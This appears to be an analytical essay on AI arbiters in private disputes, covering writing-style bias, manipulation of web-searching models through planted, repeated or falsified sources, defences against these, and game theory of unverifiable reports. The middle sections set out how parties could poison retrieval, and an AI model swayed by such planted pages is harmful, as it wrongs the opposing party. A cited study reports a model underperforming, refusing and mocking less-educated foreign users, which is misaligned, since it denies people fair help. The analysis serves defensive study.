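Second-language writers usually aim for the standard language, so an arbiter may misread them for different reasons than it does dialect speakers. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers of English and gave them to five models. The study measured the quality of the models' answers, not whether the models accepted the writers' claims as true.

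On questions with a right answer, the gaps were small. GPT-4o answered correctly 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and two of the five models showed no significant difference. But when the prompt correctly stated whether the writer was a native speaker, all five did significantly better for native speakers.

The models were less accurate for native speakers when inferring what rating a food review was meant to convey. GPT-4o was right for 77% of native writers' reviews and 84% of non-native writers' reviews. When it was wrong, it guessed too high about 60% of the time for native writers and 50% for non-native writers. Native speakers may have expressed their complaints more mildly. If so, polite understatement can also hurt a fluent party by making a serious grievance look minor.

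### Little formal schooling

There is less evidence about people who find writing difficult. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put different short user biographies before the same multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. One biography described a Harvard neuroscientist, and another described a man from a Russian village with little schooling and imperfect English.

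GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse on the misconception questions for less educated users and for non-native speakers. Claude's accuracy dropped the most. In one test, it answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when the prompt included no user biography, but 69.3% when the biography described an Iranian user with little education. It also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and some of its replies mocked the user's English.

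These are old models, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures. The newer *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 models, among others. It put health questions at the end of simulated conversations that gave clues to the user's first language, education or insurance. In some conditions, more than 17% of previously good answers became bad. Kondrup and colleagues can't tell whether the user's background or just the longer conversation caused this.

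Poor chatbot answers affect a dispute mainly before the case reaches the arbiter. If a tenant asks a chatbot what to put in her claim and gets a worse answer because of how she writes, she will file a weaker account.

### Complaints with the same facts

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested models' decisions on complaints about financial companies, taken from a public US database. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that varied by age, education, social class and place, while keeping every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

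On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, writers who sounded older, better educated or richer got slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap in the share of complaints that won money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money in 8.6% of cases.

Individual results varied more than these averages suggest. Between two randomly chosen styles of the same complaint, GPT-4o-mini's decisions on whether to award money differed 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini's differed 6.3% of the time. When Priest reran identical texts, GPT-4o-mini chose a different remedy in 2.8% of cases, so random variation between runs could explain most of its 3.8%.

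The facts mattered far more than the style. Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit each of 200 complaints in two ways. One version added a documented bank error, and the other recast the problem as the writer's own mistake or as something the writer had agreed to. For each system, the difference between these two versions was at least 49 times the largest style gap. This is reassuring about stereotypes, but it also suggests that missing detail is the greater danger. In the deposit case, a tenant would probably lose little by describing the leak clumsily but could lose 300 euros by forgetting to mention it. The experiment could not measure the loss from such omissions because the style rewrites were supposed to keep every fact.

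Its results may also understate the effect of style in arbitration. The models read only one side, and most complaints were apparently easy, since for 85% of them GPT-4o-mini made the same decision about money in all 36 styles. None of the styles imitated a second-language writer. There seem to be no similar experiments on asylum accounts or benefit claims, although many of those claimants write in a second language and have few documents.

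Polished complaints seem to fare better with human staff. Shin and Kim studied more than 820,000 complaints from the same database and used software to guess which ones were written with a language model. The estimated share rose from almost nothing to about 5% after ChatGPT came out, according to *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025). According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the complaints that were probably AI-written tended to be more coherent, polite and readable, and 56% of them won compensation, compared with 37% of the rest. This is only a correlation, since early ChatGPT users may have been better educated or had better-documented complaints.

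### A nationality on the label

A writer's stated origin can affect a model's judgement even when the text itself gives no sign of it. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich collected 192,000 ratings from four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, of how far they agreed with statements on 24 controversial topics. UZH News' *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when no source was named. When the prompt attributed the same text to "a person from China", all four agreed with it less. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by as much as 75%.

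This experiment measured agreement with opinions. A model might reasonably use an author's nationality to interpret an ambiguous political statement, but that justification doesn't apply to a dispute over who scratched a floor. An arbitration service can easily remove nationality from the file when it isn't relevant, though names and addresses may still reveal it.

### Remedies and their costs

The service could have a model rewrite both accounts in plain standard language before the arbiter reads them. When Priest did this to 500 complaints, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94% and its social-class gap by 87% on the three-step scale of remedies. The gaps in awards of money fell less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for class. The model still responded to the facts as strongly as before. But two of Jev's gaps reversed, so that complaints written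 in younger and less educated styles did better. Decisions about the same complaint also did not become detectably more consistent.

Rewriting can also change the evidence. Two other models checked a sample of the rewritten complaints for changes that could affect the remedy. At least one model flagged such a change in 6.5% of the sample, but only 0.2% were flagged by both, so the true rate is unclear. Each party should therefore approve the rewritten version of its own account, and the original should stay in the file. A party with poor English may struggle to check formal English, so the service might have to read the text back in the party's own language.

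Spoken intake would help people who find it easier to talk about a dispute than to write about it. Its main drawback is transcription errors. Abdullah and Orji cite research in which official court transcribers misrecorded AAVE testimony often enough to distort the record. Such an error can later look like a lie. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), on using language models to draft police witness statements, warns that a misread idiom could leave a witness contradicting their own statement under cross-examination. If the recording is kept, the transcript can be checked against it.

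Both parties could fill in a structured form covering when the damage appeared, who reported it and what documents they have. This should help most with missing detail, and short answers leave less room for writing style to affect the decision. However, forms can also be difficult for people with limited literacy, and they leave out anything the designer didn't think to include. Follow-up questions can fill some of the gaps.

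Help with drafting can also keep complaints from failing on formal grounds. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a chatbot for Indian consumers, whose complaints often fail because they go to the wrong body or don't meet legal requirements. But a drafting model can turn a tenant's "I think he said it was clean" into a confident claim that the tenant never meant to make. Such help could also close the gap in polish between the two sides, but it widens the gap if only one side uses it.

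A rule that parties must disclose AI help could put those who used it at a disadvantage. In the Zurich experiment, most models agreed slightly less with a text when it was attributed to another AI. A service that offers the same drafting help to both parties could record its use without telling the arbiter.

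## Looking up the facts: retrieval and planted sources

An arbiter that can search the web isn't limited to what the parties wrote. If the landlord in the deposit case asks for 700 euros to sand and varnish a floor, the arbiter can look up what other firms charge. But the parties can publish web pages too, so search gives them a second way to put statements in front of the arbiter. The American Arbitration Association's service mostly avoids this by limiting its model to the parties' filings, though a party could still file a web page as an exhibit.

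### From an account to a citation

A search-based check usually has six steps, and an interested party can influence all of them:

1. *Splitting the account into claims.* The model picks out statements it could check. The landlord could include many true ones about prices and products, and an arbiter that confirms them may also trust him on points that nobody can check.
2. *Writing queries.* Queries tend to reuse words from the account, so an unusual term can steer the search towards pages that use the same term.
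3. *Ranking pages.* Search engines tend to favour established sites, which helps a letting company more than a private tenant.
4. *Reading passages.* Models often answer from the short extracts in the search results without opening the pages, according to *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026). Such answers are more likely to be out of date and to cite sources unfaithfully. A party that publishes a page can put its claim near the top and the qualifications further down.
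5. *Weighing conflicts.* When pages disagree, a party gains if more of them seem to take its side.
6. *Giving a verdict with citations.* A citation makes a finding look independently checked, even if one of the parties wrote the cited page.

### Public facts and private events

Search works well for public facts, such as the price of varnishing, the date of a storm or a company's refund policy. People with no stake in the dispute have usually recorded them, and one party would struggle to outweigh all those records.

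Retrieval works badly for private events, such as what the landlord said when he took back the keys. If the arbiter searches for that, the only relevant result may be an online review in which the tenant complains that he called the flat clean and then charged her for cleaning. The review just repeats her account. The arbiter could also conclude very little from finding nothing, because most such conversations leave no trace online.

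A *data void* is a topic with little reliable information online, and nearly every private dispute is one. Before searching, an arbiter should therefore identify which claims it can check online. It could look up how long varnish usually lasts, but it should ask the landlord how old this varnish is.

### What makes a page convincing

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early study, found that how closely a web page matched the question affected models' answers more than signs that the page was reliable. The study gave models contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with one real web passage supporting each answer. It measured each passage's win rate, which is how often a model gave the answer the passage supported. Passages that closely matched the question had higher win rates with every model except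 GPT-4. Adding one sentence that named the question raised a passage's win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered it.

This doesn't show that the models disregarded reliability. Wan and colleagues had removed web addresses and publication dates, which left the models few ways to judge a source. Another model had written the added references, so ignoring them was not necessarily a mistake.

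*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) later put the sources back, giving 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and things, with each fact attributed to a fictional source. The models generally preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

Repetition reversed this preference. Showing one social media user's version twice moved the models' answers towards it by an average of 30 percentage points. Two copies from two different users moved the answers by 34 points, but a single copy attributed to both users moved them by only 6. The models seem to have responded to repeated text much more than to the number of sources. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. The models had to answer without reasoning first,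 so a current arbiter that reasons first may do better.

Changing the wording doesn't remove the effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models on sets of up to ten documents that all opposed the model's initial answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for documents with distinct content.

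### Falsified legal references

An official-looking document can mislead a model on questions it would otherwise answer correctly from memory. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one act repeals another. Models answered from memory, with the correct legal texts, or with texts in which details such as dates or the scope of a rule were altered to point towards a wrong answer. The prompt allowed models to discount misleading material. The researchers ran a similar test with medical exam questions.

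The table shows accuracy for four of the seven models. Guessing among the four options would score about 25% on the legal questions.

| Model | Law, from memory | Law, correct texts | Law, falsified texts | Medicine, falsified texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
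| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash must have missed many questions that it would have answered correctly from memory. Even partial falsification lowered scores sharply. GPT-OSS 20B fell from 88.4% with correct texts to 35.7% when a fifth of the material was false.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the problem is worse in law than in medicine and worse in larger models. Their figures only partly support this. With falsified texts, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law. The larger models mostly came from different families than the smaller ones. Where the study tested two sizes from one family, the larger Qwen3 did slightly better than the smaller one on falsified legal texts, and the two GPT-OSS models scored about the same.

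Deferring to the supplied text is also often sensible, because laws change after a model's training ends. An arbitration service can solve most of this problem by fetching statutes from the official source instead of relying on a party's copy. It can't do the same for a fact like what made the tenant's cupboard swell, which has no official source.

### One planted page

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often content from a fabricated page appears in a search assistant's answer. They invented 56 harmless false stories, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

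The page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The rate was 56% for pages on the most visible sites and zero for those on the least visible. Features that supposedly make AI assistants more likely to use a page had no detectable effect.

Of the 149 answers that repeated a page's content, 73% gave no warning about it, so about 22% of all answers repeated a fabrication without expressing doubt. Asking a sceptical question instead of a neutral one barely changed how often answers repeated the page's content (28% versus 31%), but it raised the share of those answers that included a warning from 16% to 41%.

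The planted page appeared in 39% of answers when the question contained extra terms from it. This suggests that a party would gain modestly if the arbiter's queries included the party's own terms.

An arbiter would also have the other party's account, which might contradict the planted page. But Guerra and colleagues tested only one page per topic, and a party could publish several.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

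The best-known case of suspected planting is the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with material for them to find.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with some caution. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, not publishing all of them, and counting claims even when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. In their own test, references to Pravda sites came almost entirely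 from narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered, so they blame data voids more than deliberate grooming.

Thirteen prompts are too few to show how common the problem is, but a much larger audit also found that the Pravda network played a small part. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation. The answers were generally factual.

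An arbiter that searches in the language of each party's account could therefore read quite different sources for the two sides. Running every search in the same set of languages would be safer.

The rates are much higher when researchers deliberately choose data voids. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims that had little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, including answers that attributed or disputed it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34%. Answers to at least one question also varied widely between runs. Over eight runs, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence that Russia had captured a particular village to stating as fact that it had.

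The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers, and its results fall in between. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported claims by a sanctioned Russian foundation, another 31% used the claims without naming the source, and 52% rebutted them.

These figures are hard to compare because the studies addressed different questions and measured different things. The high rates for data voids are probably the most relevant to private disputes. It makes little difference to the losing party whether the winner meant to influence a model or happened to write the only page on the subject.

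### Circular support

Suppose the landlord is a large letting company that issues a press release saying an inspection found no leaks in the building. A trade site, a local newspaper and a news aggregator reprint it. The arbiter finds four pages that agree, but their support is circular because all four contain only what the company said about itself. Lawfare describes a political version, in which a false story spreads through many fringe sites and AI systems then reinforce it.

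Reprints are common even when nobody intends to deceive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English-language news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. In a labelled sample of these matches, most of the real copies came from news agencies, syndication or outlets with the same owner, and a few came from press releases.

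They also tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people after reading reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
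| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as strong confirmation, although they accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but the model accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only evidence.

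Language models may overcount related sources even when they identify the connection. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models checking medical claims give too much credit to separate publications from the same clinical trial.

### Tracing where a page came from

An arbitration service could label each page with its original source and any connection to a party, but a judge might overreact to the labels. In the experiment with copies, the note about a shared source stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting false claims, but the model also accepted almost none of the true ones. That is too strict, because three copies are about as strong evidence as one report, and one report had persuaded the model 64% of the time. An honest party with only one source would lose before such a judge. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for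 every claim with the note, which is more reasonable.

The researchers supplied the note themselves, but a real service would have to work out who copied whom. It could also give more weight to official bodies and newspapers, but this would hurt people whose evidence comes from obscure sources. A little-known local floor repairer's price list is probably better evidence of the cost of varnishing than a national newspaper article.

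Blocking known bad sites seems to be of limited help. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in 1 of 34 matched answers, down from 30. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). A blocklist would also miss a site that a party created for one dispute.

### Ignoring pages newer than the dispute

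A service could disregard any page first published after the dispute began. The planted pages in the study by Guerra and colleagues were 25 days old when the assistants' answers were collected, so this rule would have excluded them all from a dispute that began a month before the collection. No published experiment seems to have tested the rule in arbitration.

The date shown on a page is weak evidence, because whoever runs the site can change it. The date on which an independent web archive first saved the page is harder to fake, but archives often miss small sites, so requiring an archived date would exclude some honest pages. It also wouldn't stop a company that expected the dispute from publishing first.

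The rule can also exclude good recent evidence. If, two months after the tenant moved out, the manufacturer of her kitchen tap recalled it for leaking, the recall notice would support her. A better rule would admit late pages from people with no stake in the dispute and treat late pages from a party or its associates as part of that party's account.

### Removing copies

Metales and colleagues tested this defence by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles. Their system grouped reports that seemed to come from the same source and showed the judge one from each group. The table shows how often the two judges then accepted false claims spread in three ways.

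| Judge | No grouping | Copies | Rewrites | Rewrites with invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 57–67% | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 | 56–62% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

The grouping also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. The honest parties harmed by this are likely to be those whose few supporting reports happen to look alike.

Ordinary duplicate detection caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded. A second test, which checks whether a report names any people, places or organisations that an earlier one didn't, caught most of the rewrites but only 17% of naturally occurring articles that drew on the same source. Neither method detects when the operators of separate sites agree to publish the same lie in different words.

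Deleting copies can also discard information, since a newspaper that reprints a press release may add a new fact. For these cases, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares deletion with other remedies, such as discounting sources that overlap. Reviewers of medical research link all the reports of one study and keep what is useful in each, and an arbiter could do the same with web pages.

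Another option is to train the model to disregard repetition. Schuster and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 4B and also instructed it to consider credibility. The training and instruction together cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences between sources. They tested this only on simple factual conflicts, so it may not work in disputes.

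### Letting both parties answer the sources

The service could send both parties everything the arbiter found and let them reply before it decides. The tenant may know that an "independent" review site belongs to the landlord's brother, which an automated check would not easily discover. The American Arbitration Association already lets parties comment on summaries of their filings, so a service with search could show them the sources at the same stage.

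The parties need to see every page the model retrieved, because the citations alone can be misleading. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced its answer most, and compared its choice with the document whose removal changed the answer most. The two matched for only 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing. GDI also found that one of the two ways Claude searched the web produced no citations.

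The replies should go into a fresh prompt with both accounts, since Suttle and Lillis found that some models are more easily swayed by an argument when it comes as the user's reply.

This defence delays the award and makes more work for the parties. It also favours whoever has the time and skill to investigate a list of websites, so a tenant who struggles with written English may need help to use it. It protects her only if she knows, or can find out, what is wrong with a page.

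## Why unverifiable reports cannot by themselves make honesty pay

An arbiter cannot find out by searching how clean a tenant's flat was on the day she left. She and the landlord both know, but they have no photographs and no written record of what he said. Suppose he should keep 50 euros for cleaning if only the oven was dirty, and 200 if the whole flat was. The arbiter can charge her 50 when both report that only the oven was dirty, and 200 when both report that the whole flat was. It also has to decide what to charge when he reports that the whole flat was dirty and she reports that only the oven was.

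Suppose that charge is *x* euros. If the flat was clean, the landlord gets 50 euros by being honest and *x* by lying, so honesty is his best choice only if *x* is at most 50. If the flat was dirty, the tenant pays 200 euros by being honest and *x* by lying, so honesty is her best choice only if *x* is at least 200. No charge meets both conditions. If the arbiter charges the midpoint, 125 euros, the landlord can gain 75 euros by lying about a clean flat, and the tenant can gain the same amount by lying about a dirty one.

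### The general proof

The same problem arises with any number of possible states of the world. Let *t*(*a*, *b*) be the amount the landlord keeps when he reports state *a* and the tenant reports state *b*. The proof assumes that both parties know the true state, that the amount depends only on their two reports, and that the landlord always wants it higher and the tenant always wants it lower.

Suppose honesty is an equilibrium, meaning neither party can gain by lying if the other is honest. Take any two states, *s* and *s′*.

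1. In state *s*, the landlord must not gain by reporting *s′*, so *t*(*s′*, *s*) ≤ *t*(*s*, *s*).
2. In state *s′*, the tenant must not gain by reporting *s*, so *t*(*s′*, *s′*) ≤ *t*(*s′*, *s*).

Together these give *t*(*s′*, *s′*) ≤ *t*(*s*, *s*). The same argument with the states swapped gives *t*(*s*, *s*) ≤ *t*(*s′*, *s′*), so the two amounts are equal. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium only if the arbiter awards the same amount whatever happened.

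That amount can still be sensible on average. If 60% of flats are clean, the average fair charge is 110 euros, and an arbiter could charge that every time. But every tenant who left a clean flat would pay 60 euros too much, and every landlord whose flat was left dirty would get 90 euros too little.

The result applies only to facts for which the only evidence is the parties' word. The award can vary with the invoices and photographs, but it can't differ between two states that would produce the same documents.

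### The same game in every state

Another way to see this is that the parties are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. These are the charges if the arbiter splits the difference:

| | Tenant reports "clean" | Tenant reports "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord reports "clean" | 50 | 125 |
| Landlord reports "dirty" | 125 | 200 |

The landlord does better by reporting "dirty" whatever the tenant reports, and the tenant does better by reporting "clean" whatever the landlord reports, so the charge is always 125. The true state of the flat doesn't change what either of them can write, what they want or how the arbiter responds, so they play the same game in every state. Because the game is zero-sum, it has a single value, here 125. The landlord can guarantee that he receives at least that much, and the tenant can guarantee that she pays no more.

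If *s* and *s′* stand for whole strategies instead of reports, the same two inequalities show that every equilibrium gives the same expected award, even when parties can lie, hedge or write at length. Follow-up questions don't change this result if nobody can check the answers, because the answers are just more reports.

The result also holds for a more capable model. However it reasons, the model turns two accounts into an award, or into a set of possible awards with probabilities, and the proof covers every such rule. If the model learns that liars tend to add vivid detail, liars who know this will leave the detail out. To do better, the model needs something the proof excludes, such as a document or a kind of account that only an honest party can produce.

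### Changing the assumptions

The result can fail if any of its assumptions is false. One is that what the parties want doesn't depend on the truth. This is false when they are reporting their own preferences, as when a tenant and a landlord choose a day for a plumber's visit and each wants it as close as possible to the day they prefer. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2018) describes a rule for such choices that takes the median of the reported preferences, or the lower of the two middle ones when the number is even. With two people, the rule gives the earlier day. If the tenant prefers Tuesday and the landlord prefers Friday, the visit is on Tuesday. The landlord can't make it later by misreporting, and asking for Monday would move it further from Friday, so he may as well be honest.

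That works because each party reports what they want. It works less well if the parties speak through representatives who can change their reports. Babaioff and colleagues show that no rule can then both guarantee a reasonably good outcome and make honesty everyone's best choice regardless of what the others do. If a party swaps two options in her report, her representative should swap them back.

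The parties may also know different things, for example if the tenant saw the flat in the morning and the landlord saw it in the evening. Each report is then evidence about the other, but this doesn't help as long as every euro one party loses goes to the other. Each party can still secure the value of the game whatever it saw, so what it saw doesn't change the award it can expect. Correlated knowledge becomes useful when the arbiter can reward or charge one party without doing the opposite to the other.

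Fines are one way to make honesty pay. Suppose that when the reports conflict, the arbiter makes the tenant pay the landlord 125 euros for cleaning and also makes each of them pay 100 to a charity. A landlord who lies about a clean flat then ends up with 25 euros, rather than the 50 from telling the truth, and a tenant who lies about a dirty one pays 225 rather than 200. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since neither party gains by lying when the other is honest.

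It is also an equilibrium for both to report "clean" every time, or for both to report "dirty" every time. If the landlord expects the tenant to report "clean" even though the flat was dirty, he gets 50 euros by agreeing and 25 by telling the truth. The fines may therefore favour whoever can convince the other that they will never back down. The fines also punish honest people who remember the same event differently.

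Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, also points out that a decision-maker could threaten to choose something bad for everyone if two reports conflict, but would not want to carry out the threat once they did. An arbitration service could partly solve this by writing that penalty into its rules.

If failing to settle costs both parties money, the game is no longer zero-sum, and a mediator can use this to encourage honesty. Hard evidence also changes the result, because what a party can file then depends on what happened.

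### The revelation principle

A more elaborate procedure, perhaps with private interviews and several rounds of argument, would not get around the proof. This follows from the revelation principle, which Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, attribute to Roger Myerson. For any equilibrium of any procedure, there is a simpler procedure that leads to the same outcomes and in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

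The simpler procedure gives the landlord an agent who knows the original procedure perfectly. The landlord tells the agent what happened, and the agent makes whatever statements would have served the landlord best in the original procedure. Since the agent already does this for him, the landlord gains nothing by lying to the agent. To learn what procedures can achieve, we therefore need to examine only those in which the parties report honestly. If none of these can make the award depend on the facts, no other procedure can.

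The principle doesn't imply that people will be honest in practice. Honesty may be only one of several equilibria, as it is with the fines. The procedure must also use the reports only as promised. If the agent passed the landlord's admissions on to the arbiter, the landlord would stop confiding in him.

### One party with a modest bias

A party's word can carry some information if the party's interests partly match the arbiter's. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows the true state and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. Suppose the fair amount for the landlord to keep is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,200 euros. He would like to keep 120 euros more than is fair, but would be ashamed to take more than that. The arbiter hears only from him and wants him to keep exactly the fair amount.

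The claimant can't credibly report the exact amount, because he would add 120 euros to every claim if the arbiter believed him. But he can credibly report whether the amount is low or high, as long as the line between the two is in the right place.

Put the amounts on a scale from 0 to 1, so that his bias *b* is 0.1. For *N* intervals, the first has length:

[1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)] / *N*

Each later interval is 4*b* longer than the one before. With two intervals, the first has length 0.3 and the second 0.7. With three, the first would have a negative length, so two is the maximum.

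The dividing line is therefore at 0.3, or 360 euros. After "low", the arbiter awards 180, the middle of the lower interval. After "high", it awards 780. A landlord who deserves exactly 360 wants 480, which is 300 away from both awards, so he is indifferent between them. Landlords who deserve less prefer to report "low", and those who deserve more prefer to report "high".

A line at 600 would fail. The awards would be 300 and 900, and a landlord who deserved 540 would want 660. Because 660 is closer to 900 than to 300, he would falsely report "high".

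Smaller biases allow more intervals, while a bias of 300 euros or more leaves only one, so the message carries no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such interval equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

People tend to be more honest than this model predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which senders revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and others in which receivers trusted senders too much. An arbiter can therefore learn something from real parties' unverified reports, but parties who exploit its trust will do better than those who don't.

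### Two informed parties

Hearing a second informed party helps only under certain conditions. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) analyze a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. In equilibrium, the experts never reveal everything. If both are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing. If their biases are opposed and at least one is moderate, consulting both is better than consulting either alone, and they fully reveal the truth over part of the range of possible states.

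But if both parties are extremists, they reveal nothing. A landlord and a tenant who each simply want as much money as possible are extremists in this sense. Competition between opposed parties worked much better in Milgrom and Roberts's model because the parties in it had hard evidence.

Battaglini shows that full honesty is sometimes possible in theory when two opposed experts with limited biases report at the same time. But this result depends on the decision-maker drawing rather arbitrary conclusions when the reports conflict. The honest equilibrium breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that an expert is mistaken, so it is a poor model for disputes about what people remember.

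He found a more robust solution for decisions with two dimensions. Suppose an arbiter has to settle both how much the landlord keeps and when the lease ended. The landlord wants to keep too much but wants the date to be correct. The tenant wants too late a date but wants the amount to be correct, because her insurer is paying. The arbiter can then ask the landlord about the date and the tenant about the money, and neither has a reason to lie.

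Full revelation requires that the parties' interests be neither exactly aligned nor exactly opposed. Dividing the deposit into the floor, the cupboard and the cleaning doesn't add useful dimensions, because both parties care only about the total. The published version, Battaglini (2002), describes full revelation as generically possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large, but two people fighting over a single sum of money are an exception.

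### What a mediator can add

Goltsman and colleagues compared negotiation, mediation and arbitration in the one-sender model. The table applies their formulas to the landlord who wants 120 euros too much. It shows the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

| Procedure | Typical error in the award |
|---|---|
| Nobody listens to the landlord | 346 euros |
| He sends one message to the decision-maker | 211 euros |
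| A mediator recommends an award | 208 euros |
| An arbiter follows the best binding rule | 112 euros |

The best binding rule gives the landlord whatever he asks for, up to 1,080 euros. If he deserves 600, he asks for 720 and gets it. This illustrates the revelation principle, because under an equivalent rule the arbiter would ask him for the fair amount and add 120. He can safely be honest only because the arbiter has committed to overpaying him. If the arbiter used his honest report to award exactly 600, he would go back to exaggerating.

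A mediator can't bind the decision-maker. One that only passes on or censors the landlord's messages adds nothing, because the landlord could have been vague himself. To help, the mediator must add some noise. In one optimal scheme, it recommends 120 euros in about 0.8% of cases, whatever the landlord reports. The noise makes each message slightly less informative, but it also weakens the link between the landlord's report and the award, so he is willing to reveal more.

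The improvement here is tiny, and two rounds of direct talks could achieve it without a mediator. A mediator does better than any finite negotiation when the landlord's bias is between 150 and 600 euros. When the bias is above 600 euros, even a binding arbiter can do no better than award 600 every time.

Mediation is more useful when failing to settle costs both sides money. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two parties who each privately know whether they are strong or weak, and fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. The model is about war, but it also fits a dispute that could end up in court.

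Suppose going to court would use up 240 of the 1,200 euros. Each party independently has a 40% chance of having a strong case. In court, equally strong parties would get 480 each, while a strong party would get 720 against a weak one's 240. The mediator asks each of them in confidence how strong their case is, then follows this plan:

- If both report a weak case, it proposes 600 each.
- If only one reports a strong case, it proposes 720 for that party and 480 for the other three quarters of the time, and 600 each otherwise.
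- If both report a strong case, it proposes 600 each 37.5% of the time, and otherwise ends the mediation and leaves them to go to court.

A weak party gets 564 euros on average whether it is honest or pretends to be strong, so it has no reason to lie. If the mediator never gave up, a weak party that pretended to be strong would get 654 euros on average.

The plan also depends on confidentiality. A strong party who knew that the other was weak would reject 600 and get 720 in court. But under this plan, a strong party who is offered 600 can infer only that the other is equally likely to be strong or weak. Going to court would then be worth 600 on average, so the party has no reason to refuse. Hörner and colleagues show that a mediator using this kind of plan can prevent as many conflicts as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

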